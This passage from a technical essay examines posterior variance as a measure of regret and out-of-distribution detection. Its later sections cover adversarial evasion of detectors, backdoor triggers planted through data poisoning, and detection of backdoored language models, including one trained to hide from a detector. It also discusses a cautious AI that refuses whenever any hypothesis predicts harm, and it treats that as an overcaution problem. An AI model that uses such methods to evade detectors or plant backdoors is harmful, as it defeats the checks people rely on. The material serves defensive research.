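Nobody can avoid the first term. The second is the regret, the part of the error that would disappear if the model knew the true function. A Bayesian model treats each posterior sample $f_w$ as a candidate for the true function and predicts their average $\bar f$, so its expected regret is

$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[\left(\bar f(x) - f_w(x)\right)^2\right] = \operatorname{Var}_w\left[f_w(x)\right].$$

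The posterior variance is therefore the avoidable error expected at $x$ under the model. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the variance and the error no longer match exactly if the model can't represent the true function. All the samples can then be wrong in the same direction, and their variance doesn't include that shared error.

### One model and three kinds of unfamiliar input

A model with one input shows how the two scores can disagree. Let the prediction be $f(x) = wx$, where $w$ has prior variance 1 and the noise has variance 1. The training inputs come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If there are 100 of them and their squares add up to 100, the posterior variance of the prediction is $x^2/101$.

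Now suppose the OOD inputs come from a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, a case that Li and colleagues use to criticise detectors based on density. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)} = \exp\left(\frac{x^2 - (x-2)^2}{2}\right) = e^{2x-2}.$$

| Input | Posterior variance | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.089 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 7.4 |

The input −3 is about 3,000 times more probable under the ID distribution than under the OOD one, so it almost certainly isn't OOD. Yet it looks more suspect than 2 because its variance is higher. The variance is still correct as an estimate of regret, since the expected avoidable error at −3 is more than twice that at 2.

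Estimating the ID density accurately would not help, because −3 is also rarer than 2 under that density. Li and colleagues show that a deliberately bad estimate works better here. A Gaussian with variance 1 fits the ID data best when its mean is 0, but detection is best when the mean moves towards minus infinity. Low density then means a large $x$, which is also the criterion given by the likelihood ratio.

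How well the variance does depends on the OOD distribution. The table uses the same trained model throughout.

| OOD inputs | AUC of the variance | Best possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted: mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 0.855 | 0.921 |
| Narrow: mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.937 |
| Wide: mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 0.795 | 0.795 |

The narrow distribution could describe a broken sensor whose readings stay close to zero. Every posterior sample predicts almost the same value near zero, so a detector that uses the variance ranks the broken readings as more familiar than most normal ones. With the wide distribution, the variance and the likelihood ratio both rise with distance from zero, so no score could do better than the variance.

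The best ranking for the narrow distribution is the exact reverse of the best ranking for the wide one, so any detector built from ID data alone must do badly on at least one of them, even if it uses the exact $p_I$. Posterior variance performs worse than the likelihood ratio, but so does every other method that uses no information about the OOD inputs.

Paplhám and colleagues built a richer one-dimensional example, in which the true function oscillates quickly in one region, the labels are noisy in another, and training data are scarce in a third. They knew every quantity exactly and spread the OOD inputs evenly. They took the best score for minimising regret and the best score for detecting OOD inputs, and used each to select the 20% of inputs with the highest values. The regret score selected inputs where the prediction was wrong, while the OOD score selected inputs where there were few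 training data. Of the inputs selected by either score, at most 35% were selected by both.

### Fourteen methods on the same images

To find out whether the difference matters in practice, Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They treated the shares of these labels as the true class probabilities, which let them calculate the regret of every prediction. They measured how well each method's epistemic score ordered the images by regret, with 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. The near-OOD images came from CIFAR-100, and the far-OOD images came from four other datasets.

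The table shows five methods that use posterior samples or stand-ins for them. As before, log loss corresponds to mutual information and squared error to the summed class variance.

| Method | AUC, near OOD | AUC, far OOD | Ordering of regret, log loss (lower is better) | Ordering of regret, squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 0.902 | 0.929 | 0.478 | 0.163 |
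| Last-layer Laplace | 0.872 | 0.907 | 0.476 | 0.186 |
| Dropout, rate 0.5 | 0.837 | 0.893 | 0.557 | 0.225 |
| Mean-field network | 0.831 | 0.816 | 0.375 | 0.156 |
| SWAG | 0.822 | 0.836 | 0.246 | 0.145 |

SWAG was the best of the five at finding regret and the worst at detecting near OOD images. Across all 14 methods, the ranking by log-loss regret correlated at only 0.18 with the ranking by near OOD detection and 0.04 with the ranking by far OOD detection. Random variation between training runs does not explain these low correlations, since the regret rankings from different seeds correlated at 0.93. With squared error, the correlations with near and far OOD detection were slightly higher, at 0.34 and 0.22.

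Fourteen methods are too few to measure such correlations precisely. A measured value of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.65. The correlations also varied between datasets. They were 0.64 and 0.47 on photographs of faces, where the task was to estimate how old the person looks, and their median was 0.21 across five smaller image datasets with stable rankings.

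The regret measure also compares each method's score with that method's own errors, so a method that orders its errors better is not necessarily more useful than one that makes smaller errors. An evidential network, which estimates its uncertainty in a single run, had the best ordering of log-loss regret. But its predictions were so poor that its average regret on the images it accepted, over all thresholds, was about six times that of the deep ensemble.

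### Samples that share a shortcut

Posterior samples can also agree because they have all learned the same misleading pattern. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish two kinds of tank, and every training photograph shows the first kind by day and the second kind at night. A rule based on daylight and a rule based on the tank's shape both fit the photographs perfectly, so they have the same likelihood, and the training data cannot change their relative probability. If the daylight rule is 128 times as probable as the shape rule under the prior, it is still 128 times as probable under the posterior.

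The two rules give opposite answers for a photograph of the first kind of tank at night. If each rule is fully confident, the variance across the exact posterior is

$$\frac{128}{129} \times \frac{1}{129} \approx 0.008,$$

compared with 0.25 if the rules were equally probable. Five independent samples all follow the daylight rule about 96% of the time, and their variance is then zero.

Critics of Bayesian approaches to AI safety have argued in online discussions that if ordinary training tends to produce a network that relies on a shortcut, many of the networks in the posterior will rely on it too. Sampling them would then achieve little more than training an ensemble. They add that if some other prior would discourage the shortcut, one could try to build the same preference into ordinary training.

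Yoshua Bengio is more hopeful about the posterior in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. His hypotheses are theories about the world rather than settings of a network's weights, and the prior can be proportional to $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length of a hypothesis in bits. A daylight rule seven bits shorter than the shape rule would therefore get exactly the 128 to 1 odds in the tank example. Only a tiny fraction of the hypotheses remain plausible after the AI has seen the data. Bengio wants the AI to consider all the hypotheses that remain plausible, so that it does not confidently predict safety when one of them predicts harm.

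A hypothesis with a probability of 1/129 adds little to the posterior variance, but a cautious system could still use it by refusing to act whenever any hypothesis with a probability above 0.1% predicts serious harm. The system would first have to find that hypothesis. Five samples would usually miss it, while 500 independent samples would miss it only about 2% of the time. Supporters of the Bayesian approach therefore reply that an ensemble may have to be extremely large to represent the posterior well, and that a method designed to represent it might need less computation.

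Such caution can be excessive, because some unlikely hypothesis will predict harm from almost any action. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists this overcaution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of estimating the posterior efficiently. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio describes training a predictor on an objective whose global minimum is the Bayesian predictor. Training may stop short of that minimum, and the resulting predictor could still rely on the daylight.

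### When the variance measures the right quantity

Many users want to know whether the model might be wrong because it has not learned enough, and the expected regret is the right quantity for them. They don't need to know where an input came from. If every posterior sample of a network trained on handwriting classifies a typewritten 7 correctly, flagging the image only wastes someone's time. Li and colleagues themselves say that many applications should handle such changes instead of merely flagging them. They add that designers deliberately make image networks insensitive to some changes, such as a shift in an object's position, so the networks' predictions are a poor signal that such a change has happened.

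Li and colleagues tested a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its training data covered many genres, and the OOD data consisted of sentences from image captions. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, the detectors also accepted 95% to 96% of the caption pairs. Li and colleagues count these as failures, but they seem less damaging because the caption dataset uses the same three labels, so many of the model's confident answers may have been correct. The paper does not report the model's accuracy on the caption pairs.

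This defence does not extend to the airplane. Regret is the extra error compared with the best available prediction, and a cat-dog classifier has no good prediction for an airplane. The variance could at most estimate how people would label the picture if forced to choose between "cat" and "dog". When the main danger is a new class, low regret is not reassuring, because even the best label available to the classifier is wrong.

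Disagreement may not be the best available score even for its proper purpose. For 13 of the 14 methods on CIFAR-10H, the aleatoric uncertainty estimate ranked the images by log-loss regret better than the epistemic estimate did. For the deep ensemble, the values were 0.450 and 0.478. This is possible because people and networks tended to find the same images difficult, with a correlation of 0.87 between the true aleatoric uncertainty and the regret. On images like these, disagreement has no practical advantage despite its theoretical link to regret.

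The two purposes coincide when the variance and the likelihood ratio rank inputs in the same order, as they did for the wide distribution. This generally happens when the OOD inputs are spread widely over regions with few training data and the prior leaves predictions there uncertain. For such inputs, a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel produces nearly the same ranking as the likelihood ratio, because its variance is roughly a constant minus a density estimate. The rankings differ when OOD inputs cluster where the samples agree, as with the broken sensor, or when the model predicts accurately outside the range of its training data, as the periodic model did with the sine curve.

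A user with some labelled examples from a plausible shift can compute the AUC to test how well the detector separates new inputs from familiar ones, and compare the model's error rates on flagged and accepted inputs to test whether it identifies unreliable predictions. A detector with a low AUC may still be useful for deciding which predictions to trust if the accepted inputs have few errors. If the AUC is high but the flagged inputs are no more error-prone than the rest, the detector picks out new data but not the predictions that need checking.

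## Hostile inputs and backdoor triggers

The detector is harder to rely on for security than for preventing accidents, because an attacker can study how the detector works and then choose inputs to evade it. The AUC averages over a fixed test set, but an attacker needs only one unfamiliar input with a low score.

Suppose a detector ranks 99% of OOD test inputs above every ID input and the other 1% below every ID input. Its AUC is 0.99. In ordinary use, the detector misses about one OOD input in 100. An attacker who knows which inputs it misses can submit one every time, and an attacker who doesn't know can submit random OOD inputs and has a 63% chance of finding one within 100 tries.

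A second detector ranks every OOD input above 90% of the ID inputs and below the other 10%. Its AUC is 0.90, but it can catch every OOD input while flagging 10% of the ID inputs. The first detector cannot catch the last 1% of OOD inputs without flagging everything, so the second may be safer despite its lower AUC.

*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) searched for the images that detectors handle worst instead of using a fixed test set. Each of the ten strong detectors did notably worse in more than one kind of search. Some accepted images because of their colour alone. Detectors trained to withstand small pixel changes were still vulnerable to geometric ones.

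### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model fail. The change can lower the score of an OOD input so that the detector misses it, or raise the score of an ID input to cause a false alarm. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) showed that common detectors were vulnerable in both directions. An attacker may want only to cause false alarms, because if a person has to review every alarm, too many of them make the detector useless, even if the classifier still labels every image correctly. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) found that uncertainty was easier to manipulate when the attacker didn't also need a wrong label.

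Posterior samples might help detect an adversarial input by disagreeing about it, since a change that fools one network may not fool another. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that Bayesian networks were uncertain about adversarial images and suggested using that uncertainty to detect them. But *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) presented adversarial examples that Bayesian networks misclassified with no unusual uncertainty.

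If an adversarial change makes the samples' average prediction confidently wrong, the variance of their predicted probabilities must be low. For example, when the average probability of the wrong class is 0.99, the variance of that probability across samples is at most 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. Logit variance has no such limit, but the evaluations below did not measure it.

### Attackers who know about the detector

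Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest evaluation, in *Attacking Bayes*. They assumed an attacker who knows the whole model and can draw posterior samples, and tested HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference, and variational inference over functions instead of weights.

For OOD detection, they mixed equal numbers of ID and OOD images and changed only the OOD ones. They rejected the images with the highest predictive entropy first, measured accuracy on the rest, and averaged this over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Any answer on an OOD image counted as wrong. A perfect detector gets about 85% on this measure, random rejection gets 50%, and a detector that rejects every ID image first gets about 15%. (The paper gives the limits as 87.5% and 12.5%, which treats a curved graph as a straight line.)

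| Method | Digits and clothing, unchanged | Digits and clothing, attacked | CIFAR-10 and house numbers, unchanged | CIFAR-10 and house numbers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.9% | 47.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.9% | 20.0% | 77.5% | 15.3% |
| Mean-field | 83.9% | 18.0% | 79.2% | 15.3% |
| Function-space | 84.1% | 15.5% | 80.5% | 15.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the detectors rejected nearly all the ordinary photographs before the altered house numbers, so their AUCs must have been close to 0. The attacker could change each pixel by only about 3% of its range, compared with a much more visible 30% for the clothing images. HMC did best but was still slightly worse than random rejection.

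These results are for predictive entropy, not variance. But mutual information, which measures disagreement between posterior samples, cannot exceed predictive entropy, so an attack that brings the entropy close to zero also brings mutual information close to zero. Feng and colleagues found no advantage in using epistemic uncertainty on its own.

Another experiment tested whether uncertainty could identify adversarial images that the classifier gets wrong. This partly worked against a weak attack but failed against a stronger one, even though the stronger attack targeted only the label, not the uncertainty.

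Several earlier papers had reported that Bayesian networks were naturally robust. Feng and colleagues examined the code behind four of them and found errors that had weakened the attacks or distorted the results. After correction, the accuracy reported for HMC on attacked digits fell from 97.0% to 2.2%, and that for a mean-field network fell from 93.8% to 0.1%. The corrected results also no longer supported a claim that epistemic uncertainty detects adversarial pictures of cats and dogs.

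Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, found a similar weakness in a small Bayesian network trained on digits with variational inference. The OOD images were printed letters. Very small changes to the images nearly removed the difference in predictive entropy between digits and letters. Making digits look unfamiliar was easier than making letters look familiar, so false alarms may be the more immediate problem.

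Keeping the model secret gives uneven protection. In a test on wine-quality data, attackers who had the training data but not the network's design could shift its average prediction almost as well as attackers who knew everything. In a simpler regression, attackers without the training data or the prior could not raise the uncertainty at all.

There is less evidence on ensembles. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) found that ensembles of detectors also lost AUC under the same small changes, but less than single detectors did. Those detectors measured distances between internal features, so the result supports averaging several detectors more than using their disagreement as a signal.

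### Training and smoothing as defences

A posterior doesn't by itself make a network robust, so researchers now try to add robustness. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains Bayesian networks on attacked inputs and includes attacks on entropy in its tests. Chen and colleagues had earlier trained ordinary networks on altered images from both inside and outside the training distribution, which raised the AUC under attack by 58 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Using both kinds of image matters because a classifier trained to keep its labels under attack can still have a detector that fails, as *HALO* (2025) argues with a two-dimensional example.

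Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, leave the network unchanged. They add random noise to an input many times, compute an ordinary OOD score for each noisy copy, and combine the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary across copies of the input, rather than across versions of the model. This variation is a weak signal alone, with an average AUC of 0.705 for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.837 for the median. The combination beat earlier methods by up to 40 AUC points under attack and worked against attacks in both directions, but adding more noise made detection worse on unaltered images.

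### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, and a trigger is the pattern that switches it on. For example, an attacker might add a small white square to some training digits and label those images "0". The trained classifier then outputs "0" whenever the square appears. It still classifies ordinary digits correctly, so tests on clean images don't reveal the backdoor.

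Bayesian inference treats these poisoned examples as genuine evidence. Suppose a network that has learned the trigger gives the planted label a probability of 0.99, and one that ignores the trigger gives it 0.01. Each poisoned example multiplies the odds in favour of the first network by 99, so five multiply them by about 9.5 billion. Almost every posterior sample will have learned the trigger, so the samples agree on "0".

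An attacker may instead alter the weights of a finished model. Clean data then provide no evidence about the trigger, and a network trained separately on clean data would probably disagree with the altered one when the trigger is present. But methods such as dropout, SWAG and the Laplace approximation sample only models close to one trained model. If the backdoor survives small changes to the weights, all the samples contain it.

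In *Deep Probabilistic Models to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks*, Subedar, Ahuja and colleagues (2019) measured the mutual information of 40 samples from mean-field networks trained on poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, the AUC of mutual information for separating triggered from clean images was 0.586 with 10% poisoned data and 0.501 with 50%. On digits, it fell from 0.832 to 0.516. A detector that compared internal features with those of clean held-out images, a reference the poisoned posterior lacked, had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.96 on CIFAR-10.

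Images with a backdoor trigger don't reliably have higher or lower variance than clean images. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, applied dropout to backdoored classifiers and measured the standard deviation of the top class's probability. It was clearly lower than on clean images when the trigger was a small patch, but sometimes as high or higher when the trigger was a slight warping of the whole image.

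Adversarial and triggered inputs can also shift the sample variance in opposite directions. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) observe in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* that adversarial images tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes, so small random changes to the weights often alter their labels. Triggered images lie further from the boundary and can keep their labels under weight changes large enough to alter the labels of clean images. An alarm for high variance might catch adversarial images, but catching triggered images would require an alarm for unusually low variance.

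### Comparing how losses move

Mechanistic anomaly detection tests whether a model produced an answer through its usual internal process. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) points out that the method does not assume an unusual process is a backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, April 2026) proposes a version that uses posterior samples but not their variance.

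The method needs a set of trusted inputs on which the model works normally. It then takes four steps.

1. Draw many weight settings $w$ by Langevin sampling from a distribution centred near the trained weights $w^*$:
$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$
Here $L(w)$ is the loss on some of the trusted inputs, $\beta$ sets how much that loss matters, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the samples stay near $w^*$.
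2. At each setting, record the loss of the test input and of the remaining trusted inputs. The correct label of a test input is unknown, so the method uses the label that the original model predicted.
3. Calculate the correlation between the test input's losses and those of each trusted input.
4. Average the correlations, and flag the test input if the average is low.

A model probably recognises two pictures of aeroplanes by some of the same features, such as wings. A change to the weights that damages the wing features raises the loss on both pictures. If a trigger makes the model answer "aeroplane", the same change may barely affect the loss on the triggered input, while a different change may disrupt the trigger without raising the loss on real aeroplanes.

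Here are made-up losses for four weight settings:

| Input | Losses | Variance | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.0125 | 1 |
| New aeroplane | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.0125 | 1 |
| Triggered image | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.0125 | 0 |

The last two inputs have the same variance because their losses are the same four numbers in a different order. Correlation separates them completely, and would still do so if the triggered image's losses varied only a tenth as much, because it ignores the size of the variation.

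Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that anomalous inputs often had a higher loss variance than clean ones, which suggests that nearby samples don't always agree on a triggered input. They may agree at first and then diverge once the weights move far enough to damage the backdoor, so the result depends on how widely one samples.

They attribute the low correlation to the shape of the loss. A hidden backdoor must not harm performance on clean inputs, so it should depend mainly on directions in weight space where the clean loss is nearly flat. They confirmed this pattern in a network with about 12,500 weights, but not in the larger models they tested.

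### Detection results and assumptions

The rating used for image classifiers combines the fall in the attack's success rate with any loss of accuracy on clean images. It is 0.5 with no defence and close to 1 with a perfect one. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the new method's best version for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. Comparing all the test inputs with each other raised the average to 0.97, but that requires waiting until many inputs have arrived.

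With 0.1% poisoned data, the one-at-a-time rating fell to 0.63, against 0.59 for the best alternative. Both are close to the rating of a detector that does nothing. The researchers also set each detector's threshold to maximize its rating, which requires images known to contain the trigger.

On language models, they report AUCs:

| Backdoor | Best of four detectors using internal activations | Loss correlation |
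|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer, Gemma 2 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed phrase, trained to hide its activations, Gemma 2 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The first two rows are for the longest training runs. The last row is encouraging, but the researchers trained that model to evade a Mahalanobis-distance detector, not their own, so the result does not show that their method withstands an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker might train a backdoor whose losses rise and fall with those of trusted inputs, which the paper does not test.

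The method also detected adversarial images on a clean CIFAR-10 classifier, with AUCs from 0.88 to 0.98 when it could compare all the test images. It had no clear advantage for ordinary OOD detection. A modified version that scored images one at a time had AUCs of 0.865 on near-OOD images and 0.904 on far-OOD images, slightly below the 0.880 and 0.907 for softmax confidence.

With only 50 trusted images, one version still had an AUC of 0.988 on a CIFAR-10 backdoor. But when 5% of the trusted images secretly contained the same trigger, that version's AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Computation is a bigger obstacle for language models. The method took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 and 26 for Llama 3.1, versus roughly 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors on Gemma 2. The researchers suggest using it to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged.

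### What a security test should report

A robustness figure means little without a description of the attacker, including how much they know about the model and detector, how much they can change an input, and how many attempts they get. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) notes that some earlier detectors looked robust partly because the tests allowed smaller changes or used easy OOD images, such as digits shown to a photograph classifier.

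The attack should target the score that the detector uses. A detector based on logit variance needs an attack on logit variance, averaged over posterior samples, because surviving an attack on the label or on entropy is weak evidence of robustness. Feng and colleagues also recommend increasing the permitted change to the input until the defence breaks. If it never does, the attack is probably faulty.

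Results should include the share of attacks the detector misses at several perturbation sizes, with the threshold fixed beforehand on clean data. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) gives separate AUCs for attacks on ID inputs, on OOD inputs and on both, which shows whether a detector is prone to false alarms or to misses. Backdoor tests should cover several kinds of trigger and low poisoning rates, and researchers should explain how the defender obtained trusted data.

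The language-model tests used 313 triggered prompts for each backdoor, so even a detector that caught all of them could still miss nearly 1% of similar prompts (the 95% upper bound). At that rate, an attacker who can try hundreds of prompts would probably find one that works. The bound also doesn't cover prompts written to evade the detector.
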